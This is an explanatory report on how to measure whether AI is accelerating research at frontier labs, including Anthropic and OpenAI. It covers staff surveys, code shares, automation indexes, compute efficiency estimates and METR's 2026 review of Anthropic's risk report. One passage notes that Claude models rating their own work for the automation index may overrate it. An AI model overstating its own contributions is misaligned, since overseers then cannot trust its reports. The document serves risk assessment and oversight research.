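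The dispute matters little for today's gains, but it would matter a great deal if AI did the work of many more researchers. The figures in the table are illustrations, not forecasts, and they assume fixed compute and the same 55% weight for labour as in Greenblatt's formula.

| σ between labour and compute | Research speed with 2.83 times the labour | Research speed with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
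| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 13 |
| 2.58 | 1.9 | 41 |

The value of 2.58 is one of two estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In this estimate, the companies' research compute per employee rose more than proportionally as compute became cheaper relative to wages, which suggests that compute and labour are good substitutes.

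But large models also need larger experiments. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on them, which suggests that researchers can't do without them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

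The two estimates support opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company and year. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute most companies used for research. A press report said that OpenAI used one third as much compute for research as for training in 2024, so they assumed the same ratio for every company and year. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate because it holds constant the number of large experiments a company could run. They also had to estimate many of the wages.

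They wanted the elasticity in order to judge whether AI could set off an "intelligence explosion" through better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at this rate:

improvement in A per year = constant × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

Research effort combines compute with labour. Once AI can replace researchers, better algorithms provide more labour from the same chips. The exponent φ describes whether improvements become easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, compute limits research effort, and growth becomes explosive only if φ alone exceeds 1. They find that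 fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a related test. Acceleration is self-sustaining if, with outside inputs such as human labour held fixed, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. Estimates from past progress suggest that this does not happen without additional feedback, such as AI doing some of the research. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's economists say the most uncertain step is how much improvements in model capability speed up work on algorithms. They discuss several reasons why an acceleration might stop early, including shortages of data, compute and experiments, but find none of the evidence overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

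AI companies already have some of the missing data. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how they divide their compute between uses and what share of their research budget they spend on capital such as chips. They consider both relatively straightforward to track. Measured shares of research compute would replace the roughest assumption in Whitfill and Wu's estimates. Chan and colleagues also propose recording how researchers spend their time, which would test Kwa's assumptions about coding.

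## How far can staff surveys and usage figures be trusted?

AI companies publish figures about AI's role in their own research, but usually not the ones Chan and colleagues recommend. They ask employees how much more productive AI makes them, count how much code AI writes, and rate how much of the work it leads rather than assists with. None of these figures directly measures the speed of research.

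| Figure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates of their own uplift | How useful people find AI, including for work that leaves no record | Whether they would really be that much slower without it |
| Counts of AI output | How widely staff use AI and how much it produces | Whether the output was worth having, and how long people spent directing and checking it |
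| Ratings of who leads the work | How much of the work people have handed over | Whether handing it over made research faster |

Staff surveys and usage figures are easy to collect, and they cover unreleased models that outsiders can't test. A randomized trial takes months and can fail because people no longer want to work without AI, as happened with METR's follow-up.

### What Anthropic's staff have reported

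In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, they used Claude for 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. Later estimates are much higher. Some come from Anthropic's system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compares the survey answers for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and The Decoder reports that 130 employees took part in the Mythos Preview survey. The Indian Express reports the latest figures, which come from interviews and informal polls on Slack.

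| Date | Model | Who answered | Estimated uplift | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude models of the time | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 | The AI Report |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Heavy users | Median 2, mean above 3 | Anthropic's system card |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Median 2, mean 2.5 | Todd |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 staff | 4 | The Decoder |
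| Mid-2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Staff | About 6 | The Indian Express |
| October 2026 | Strongest internal model | Staff, informally | About 12 | The Indian Express |

The estimates rose eightfold in 14 months, but Anthropic did not ask the same group the same question each time, and it summarised the answers in different ways. The mean was higher for Opus 4.5 than for Opus 4.6, the newer and stronger model. A few enthusiastic answers can raise a mean a lot. If four people answer 1.5, 2, 2 and 12, the mean is 4.4 and the median is 2. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four answers multiplied together, is 2.9. The Decoder calls the figure of 4 for Mythos Preview a median, while Todd calls it a geometric mean.

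It is also unclear what the respondents were estimating. Redwood Research considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's staff gained a factor of 4 across their whole job. Todd reports that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt put the true increase at around 1.6. The figures 4 and 1.6 could describe the same situation. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the whole job goes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6 times as fast. An employee who thought only of coding could correctly answer 4. Anthropic thinks the true figure is a bit below 4, according to The Decoder.

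Answers also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. In the survey METR published in May 2026, the median estimate was 3x for speed but 1.4x to 2x for the value of people's work. Part of the difference may come from work that people do only because AI makes it easy. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, such tasks made up 27% of the work that Claude assisted, or about 16% of all work if Claude assisted with 60% of it. Someone who includes these tasks will report a large gain in productivity, even if the tasks have little value.

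Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because a gain for individuals is not an acceleration of the whole company. Infobae also describes 12 as the upper end of the answers rather than their average. Under Greenblatt's formula, a true uplift of 12 would make research nearly four times as fast without any extra computing power. That is about twice METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. The comparison is rough because METR's estimate covers a year and the polls cover only its last month, but it is a reason to doubt that an uplift of 12 applies to all of an employee's work.

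Asking people about hours instead of productivity may not make their answers more accurate. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. After METR's Joel Becker gave a talk on that trial, an audience member argued that people remember durations especially badly, even when their sense of how productive they were agrees with other measurements (discussion account published by AI Engineer).

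### The survey behind the February risk report

Anthropic has also used a staff survey to judge whether a model was dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in any key field, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was therefore very low. Its models had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on 16 employees' answers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concluded that these answers provided little evidence about the level of risk.

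The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work as an agent). The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR rated this a significant flaw, because a company can't call a risk very low if its survey doesn't distinguish 1% from 45%.

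METR thought the survey's framing might also have encouraged low answers, though it considered this a minor issue. Anthropic had titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start that it was a main input for ruling in or out ASL-4 (AI Safety Level 4, a tier of stricter safeguards). The label on the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

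Five of the 16 employees surveyed initially chose an answer above the lowest. Anthropic messaged these five directly to clarify their views, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to suspect strong pressure, but it noted that employees may find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than in a survey. Following up only the high answers also biases the results toward low ones, because Anthropic could correct only the mistakes that made the model look too capable.

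The company then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR criticised Anthropic for counting this missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR dropped the point from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

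METR treated the small sample as another minor weakness. Even if none of the 16 people surveyed had said the model met the threshold, many other employees could still have disagreed. If one employee in six believed that the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in 20.

Anthropic's argument had a gap that more survey respondents would not have fixed. The company considered only whether AI could fully automate research, but AI could accelerate progress dramatically before then. In METR's example, AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people choose the overall direction. Research could then become much faster and bring many of the same dangers without being fully automated. METR also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research is an early proxy for automation in other dangerous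 fields, although it thought the assumption was probably correct.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't carry out research by itself in key fields, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that it had automated one. Anthropic had also privately shared more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. Based only on the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. A model that a company uses only internally has no record of public use, so a weak survey would matter more in judging its risk.

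METR recommended several improvements:

- Offer an answer such as "less than 1%", or let people enter any percentage.
- Survey more people, and describe what access they had to the model and for how long.
- Use neutral wording that doesn't present the survey as a way to rule something out.
- Report evidence that may give earlier warning, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to research.

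Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but allowed it to appear without redactions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as finding that the company's later public risk report, from August 2026, "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Staff may overestimate their own productivity, but a company that wants to show that a model is below a threshold has reasons to underestimate acceleration.

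### Shares and volumes of code

Companies can measure AI's share of new code without surveying staff, but they count it differently. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. In April 2025 he said that well over 30% of new code involved people accepting suggestions from AI, a looser description. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and its leadership puts the share above 90% if scripts and experimental code count, according to The Decoder. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Google's figures are much older than Anthropic's, so comparing them doesn't show which company now relies more on AI.

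The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much code a company produces. When AI writes 80% of the code, total output is five times as high if people still write as much as before, but unchanged if AI has only replaced typing. A rise from 2% to 80% marks a real change in how people work, but the share can't exceed 100%, so a company near that limit has almost no room to show further progress, however much its models improve.

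The amount of code people merge has no such ceiling. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person is harder to dismiss than a rise at a company that sets output targets, because Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write. But more code doesn't necessarily lead to more good results. One reader of Kwa's analysis said they could test more product ideas, and test them faster, but found good ones about as often as before. In research, the extra code may still be valuable if it helps people rule out bad ideas sooner.

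Anthropic also counts its agents, and as of August 2026 more than 30,000 were doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. This count measures how much AI the company uses rather than what it gets in return, because a stuck agent counts the same as one about to find an important improvement.

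Records of what agents did are more informative. METR analysed its staff's transcripts partly to see whether they could replace expensive trials. The study's author considered the time savings estimated from the transcripts a soft upper bound on the staff's productivity gain, and thought the true gain was substantially lower.

### Who leads the work

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale of automation levels from Epoch AI. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* explains that at AL3, AI collaborates with people, and at AL4, it leads a task from start to finish under human supervision. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. AL3 and AL4 together covered more than 90% of the work.

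The index measures a change that matters for oversight, because people who hand over a whole task may see less of how the AI does it. It does not show how much faster the work goes. If Claude had taken no time over 26% of the work and the rest had taken as long as before, the work would have gone 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, if Claude led tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up its research mainly by assisting people rather than by working autonomously. So in August the index was measuring the smaller source of the speedup, although METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon contribute more.

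Anthropic's own models made the ratings. A model may rate its own work too highly, and this error may grow with newer models, as it did for the AI judge of the Remote Labor Index. The definition of "leads" is also open to interpretation, for example when a researcher corrects an agent once halfway through a task. Roughly two thirds of Anthropic's work was at AL3, just below the threshold, so a slightly looser reading could raise the index a lot. Anthropic could test this by having people rate a random sample of work from both months without knowing when it was done.

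The rise from under 1% to 26% has already led to forecasts such as Todd's, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could almost fully automate it by the end of that year. The start and end values fit very different paths. If the share grows by another 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 51% in February 2027. But shares that begin near zero often follow an S-shaped curve. The odds that Claude led a piece of work rose about 35-fold, from roughly 1 to 99 to roughly 1 to 3, and another 35-fold rise would bring the share to 92% by the same date.

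In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Those tasks are shorter than the ones in OpenAI's definition, so tasks that take several days probably need at least as much help.

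How long an intervention takes depends on what it involves. Answering an agent's question may take a minute, whereas finding a mistake like the output limit that spoiled Epoch AI's pilot experiment could take hours. If OpenAI recorded how long people spent on each intervention, it could estimate how much time the agents save. The frequency of interventions is still more useful than the "intern" label, because it should fall as agents need less supervision.

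### Can a biased survey still show a trend?

If employees always exaggerate by the same factor, a repeated survey gives the wrong level but the right rate of growth:

reported uplift = true uplift × bias

The developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5, putting it at 1.25 when the measured value was 0.84. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor throughout 2026, their estimates of 2 in February and 12 in October would correspond to true values of about 1.3 and 8, which is still a sixfold rise. The true uplift could have stayed constant only if that factor had grown sixfold in eight months. That seems unlikely, so some of the rise is probably real. Todd similarly calls the rise from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview rapid progress, equivalent to about 16-fold a year, but doubts the absolute size of the estimates because the surveys were informal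 and the heaviest users of AI were more likely to answer.

The bias could well have grown somewhat. As agents take on longer tasks, people have to imagine doing work by hand that they have not done that way for months, or would never have started without them. News can also change their answers. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in its survey, possibly because they knew how badly developers had judged the effect of AI in the past.

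Changes in survey procedure can also look like a trend. Todd notes that four employees gave Mythos Preview a 50% chance of matching an entry-level researcher or engineer after three months of work on its scaffolding, whereas nobody thought this possible for Opus 4.6. But Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 count after contacting the five people who had initially given higher answers. It suspected that the numbers for Mythos Preview would also fall with further discussion. The initial answers to the two surveys don't show a clear increase in confidence.

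METR asked the same question about three dates to avoid changes in wording. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. But they gave all three answers in the same survey, so the first depends on memory and the last is a guess. People who believe AI is improving quickly may remember their earlier gains as smaller than they seemed at the time. Asking the same people again in March 2027 would be a better test.

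METR's experiment on a fixed research task gives a rough check on the growth that staff report. Participants were 1.8 times as fast with Claude Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's staff estimates roughly tripled, from 2 for Opus 4.6 to about 6 for Mythos 5, which Anthropic introduced in the same system card as Fable 5. The difference suggests that people exaggerate the growth as well as the level, but the evidence is weak because the models, people and work differed.

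Companies could measure the bias more directly by adding a small experiment to each survey. They could give randomly chosen employees last year's model for some of their tasks, time the work and ask the same employees how much the newer model helps. Nobody would have to work without AI, and the company would learn whether the gap between its staff's estimates and the measured gains was growing.

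## Can estimates of compute efficiency reveal a speedup?

Estimates of compute efficiency can measure research by its results instead of by asking researchers. Better algorithms and training data reduce the computation developers need to reach a given level of performance. Finding such improvements is a large part of AI research, so if AI speeds up the research, the computation needed should fall faster. Chan and colleagues expect large and sustained efficiency gains to be one signal of automation. Outsiders can estimate these gains from public models without a company's cooperation.

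### Effective compute

Analysts combine the amount of computation and the quality of the methods in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency factor

Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The efficiency factor is the compute needed to reach a given score with the methods of a reference date, divided by the compute needed with the methods used in the run. If a developer needed 100 units of compute for a certain score in 2024 and only 25 in 2025, the factor has risen from 1 to 4, and 100 units now achieve what would have taken 400 with the 2024 methods.

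According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and if efficiency rises tenfold, it grows 50-fold. These rates cover everything that goes into training a model, so they aren't comparable with the 52-fold speedup that Anthropic's models achieved on one piece of training code.

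### From old models to a yearly rate

The simplest method is to choose a level of performance and find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that such results depend on the level chosen. Early methods could reach an easy level with only a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to have saved little. The same early methods might have needed an enormous amount to reach a hard level, which makes the saving look huge.

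Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead fitted one formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It predicts a model's error in guessing the next piece of text from N, the number of values the model learns, and D, the amount of text it learns from:

error = A/N^α + B/D^β

"Algorithmic progress in language models" fits a formula in which each parameter and each unit of training data counts for more in later models, by a percentage that compounds over time. It attributes any drop in error that model size and data don't explain to better methods. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is close to a threefold gain per year. This estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and not later stages such as reinforcement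 learning.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, using the approach behind Epoch AI's capabilities index. They assumed this relationship:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but share algorithms and data. With k, they could calculate b for other models and see how fast it rose among the most capable ones. If b rises by Δb in a year, efficiency rises by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With their averages, k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, the factor is about 6.

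In a rough calculation, the estimated gain in efficiency depends heavily on k. The capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, which means effective compute grew by a factor of e^(0.55/k). Dividing that factor by the fivefold growth in physical compute gives the gain in efficiency. The three Llama families gave values of k from 0.12 to 0.20. The gain is 20 times a year if k is 0.12, but 3 times a year if k is 0.20. The paper's own range across the families is 1 to 50.

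MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives higher figures. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The post used an index of ten benchmarks from the company Artificial Analysis. For each level on the index, the author drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. For individual levels, the fall ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Considering other evidence as well, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

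MIRI measured catch-up, which can be much faster than progress at the frontier. Once one company has reached a level of capability, others know it is possible and can train smaller models on the first model's output, a technique called distillation. The speed of catch-up affects how quickly dangerous abilities spread, but it is a poor measure of how quickly leading laboratories make discoveries.

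The method is also sensitive to errors in compute estimates, because the model that used the least compute sets the line, and underestimating its compute pulls the line down. An early version of the analysis gave about 200-fold a year until the author found wrong compute figures for a couple of models. A reader suspected that two inefficient early models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high result. Removing them lowered the average to 44 but left the median at 16.

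In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was that compute efficiency grew 10-fold a year, including gains from the later stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. In late November, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, had no newer estimate of the yearly rate.

The table also includes *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which related training compute to time horizons. The last column compares each estimate's pace with a threefold yearly gain, on a logarithmic scale.

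| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range | Relative pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64, with updated data | 1 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Mostly pre-training | 3.5 | 2 to 40 | 1.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, mostly pre-training | 6 | 1 to 50 | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training | 10 | 2 to 50 | 2.1 |
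| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 | 2.5 to 3.7 |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the differences come from scope, since the higher figures include more stages of training or more copying. Estimates that agree can also mislead, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives three estimates with similar halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. One concerns pre-training, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling price of running open models. They therefore support each other less strongly than three measurements of the same thing would.

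The statistical methods also rest on doubtful assumptions. The 2024 formula treats all laboratories as equally advanced at any date, although some have better algorithms and data than others. Ho reports that the economist Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

Another difficulty is that a method's benefit may depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending these results to the largest training runs of 2023, the paper estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold over a decade, or 2.2 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of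 that gain came from the switch to transformers. For runs of 10^16 operations, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period.

If this is right, a company that trains larger models benefits more from old inventions, and an estimate that ignores scale counts the extra benefit as new progress. Efficiency could seem to rise quickly while researchers discovered very little. Its growth could also seem to slow when companies stopped enlarging their training runs, even if AI had made their researchers more productive. But the evidence is limited, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the paper extrapolated across another five orders of magnitude.

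Better data may explain much of the rest. Ho thinks most of the gains probably come from data rather than algorithms, and cites DistilBERT, an early case of distillation. It kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took 3% of the compute to train. Such figures leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so they overstate the savings for a company with no model to copy.

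### How precise would a measurement have to be?

If compute efficiency rises threefold a year, doubling that pace would raise it 3 × 3 = 9-fold a year. A sixfold yearly gain is 1.6 times the pace of a threefold one, because ln 6 ÷ ln 3 = 1.63. Choosing the 2025 estimate over the 2024 one therefore changes the pace almost as much as the doubling an analyst would be trying to detect, and moving from 3 to Ho's 10 changes it by slightly more than a doubling. Ho thinks progress may really have sped up in recent years, but the two figures can't establish this because they cover different stages of training and rest on different evidence.

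Suppose an analyst compares one year's gain with the next. The analyst accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling. The difference between the two paces, ln 9 − ln 3 = 1.10, must then be about 2.8 times its standard error, so the standard error can be at most 0.39. If both years are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, each can have a standard error of 0.39/√2 = 0.28. Each 95% interval can then extend by a factor of only about 1.7 in either direction:

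| Year | Efficiency gain | Widest 95% interval that would do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 3 | 1.7 to 5.2 |
| Doubled pace | 9 | 5.2 to 15.5 |

The published estimates are much less precise. The range around the 2025 estimate is 1 to 50, or from a sixth of the estimate to 8 times it. Using only the first Llama family narrows the range to 2 to 10, but this is still too wide and ignores the disagreement between families. The estimates are also averages over several years of models, but the analyst needs a separate figure for each year.

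Detecting a doubling sooner is even harder, because after six months at twice the pace, models would be only √3 = 1.7 times as efficient as the old trend predicts. An error of that size in the estimated compute of a few models could hide a speedup or falsely suggest one, and many leading companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024. Differences between companies add more noise. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as one month of progress would imply that efficiency grows by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, per year.

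Applying the same method repeatedly removes some of the error. Suppose the yearly rise in capability doubled from 0.55 to 1.1 units while physical compute kept growing fivefold. Efficiency would have to account for all of the extra rise. By the rough formula, it would grow 2.5 times as fast as before with k = 0.12 and 3.4 times as fast with k = 0.20. The two values of k give very different yearly gains, but both imply a large speedup. This only works if k stays the same, and a new training method could change it.

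Analysts can detect an acceleration sooner if they use a capability score alone, without separating efficiency from compute. In simulations for the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of capability progress within two to three months, under moderate noise and with all models speeding up. But their method also produced false alarms in 38% of simulations that had no acceleration. If the pace doubled in one period out of ten and the method always detected it, only 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 23% of alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to decide what to investigate further.

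On real data, the same method showed progress becoming 1.95 times as fast around April 2024. AI wrote very little of Anthropic's code at the time. Ho and colleagues link the faster progress mainly to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the first ones appeared a few months after the estimated turning point. Progress can therefore nearly double in speed without much automation of research.

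### Was it AI?

Even a precise measurement of efficiency would not show what caused it to improve. Companies can raise efficiency by hiring people, buying chips, paying for better data or copying competitors, and they can also benefit from the scale of their training runs. Under Greenblatt's formula, 1.5 times as many researchers with 2.5 times as much compute for experiments would do research 1.5^0.55 × 2.5^0.45 = 1.9 times as fast without any help from AI. Some growth in staff and compute may be needed just to keep the pace steady as the easy improvements run out, so an analyst would have to check whether they were growing faster than before.

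Compute for experiments is especially easy to overlook because public estimates usually concern the final training run. According to a March 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final runs account for a minority of spending on research compute. A company could therefore greatly expand its experiments without visibly changing the size of its finished models.

Several internal records would help to separate the causes:

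| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Number and seniority of researchers in each team | How much of the gain could come from hiring |
| Compute for experiments, final training runs and the company's own use of AI | Whether researchers had more chips, and whether AI did more of the work |
| Sources and cost of training data | How much came from better data or from copying other models |
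| Researchers' time by activity | Whether people had handed work over to AI |
| Test runs with old and new methods at several sizes | How much came from new methods and how much from scale |

The test runs would give the most direct evidence of efficiency. A company could train small and large models with last year's methods, then add the new algorithms and the new data separately. Chan and colleagues note that accurate estimates may require training models the company will never use in its products, though concentrating on the later stages of training could reduce the cost.

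The other records need careful interpretation. A company may keep hiring while it automates, because people become more valuable in the work that AI can't yet do. More compute for internal AI use could reflect a growing business, so Chan and colleagues suggest comparing it with the compute that serves customers. Even a gain from better data may come partly from AI, since models now write some of the data. To credit AI with an improvement, the company would also have to record who proposed and tested it, and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

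Outsiders lack most of these records. Data on how a company divides its compute reveals its resources and how productively it uses them, and Chan and colleagues rate this data as highly sensitive. Detailed figures on researchers' time could expose a company's priorities, and collecting them raises privacy concerns among staff. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, but this provides little information about experiments. Chan and colleagues therefore propose confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. A company can also open its records to an outside assessor, as Anthropic did when it gave METR internal efficiency data in 2026.

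## Has AI sped up progress at a frontier laboratory?

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal records to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its assessment, published on 5 November, was the first of its kind at a leading laboratory. Much of the evidence is secret, and the main result that outsiders can inspect comes from a capabilities index.

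### How an index measures the pace of progress

A single benchmark can't track progress for long. Early models all score near zero on a hard benchmark, and later models all score near 100% on an easy one, so models can improve a lot while their scores barely change. An index avoids this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty.

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, uses the approach that Ho and colleagues described in 2025. Every model has an ability, C, and every benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α:

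expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepness values that best reproduce all the known scores. The models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks. If an old model shares some benchmarks with a newer one, and the newer one shares others with the newest, that overlap is enough to put all three on one scale.

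On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, one at 170 88% and one at 180 95%. Each extra 10 points of ability adds less to the score, so the index can keep rising steadily while a benchmark levels off.

The same property makes the index less reliable near a benchmark's ceiling. In this example, an increase from 95% to 97% adds more than 5 points of ability, but a few faulty questions could cause that increase. Other benchmarks reduce the effect of such errors only if some of them are still hard enough. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

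The size of an index point is arbitrary, but it cancels out when an analyst divides the present pace by an earlier one to get the acceleration. The analyst must still assume that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down, which nobody can verify directly.

Anthropic's version, the AECI, includes internal as well as public benchmarks and covers unreleased models, so AECI scores are not comparable with ECI scores. Its advantage is that it tracks the company's newest work months before the public sees it. But outsiders can't rerun the private tests, and a company may gradually train its models towards the abilities its own tests measure.

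The measured acceleration also depends on when the faster period is taken to begin. Anthropic gave two estimates in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. If the faster period starts with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it starts with Claude Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, the pace rose to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The second estimate mostly reflects one model's jump, so it is a poor guide to a lasting trend.

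### What METR measured

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the assessment. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The blogger Zvi quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included benchmark scores for internal models, past gains in the efficiency of pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents, and surveys of staff by team. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

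The data included three new, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that they were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that they finished training between July and October 2026.

With these models included, METR found that AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025, according to the METR passage quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

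METR based its overall judgement partly on the secret evidence. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Progress that used to take 24 months would take about 18 months at the lower rate and 8 months at the higher.

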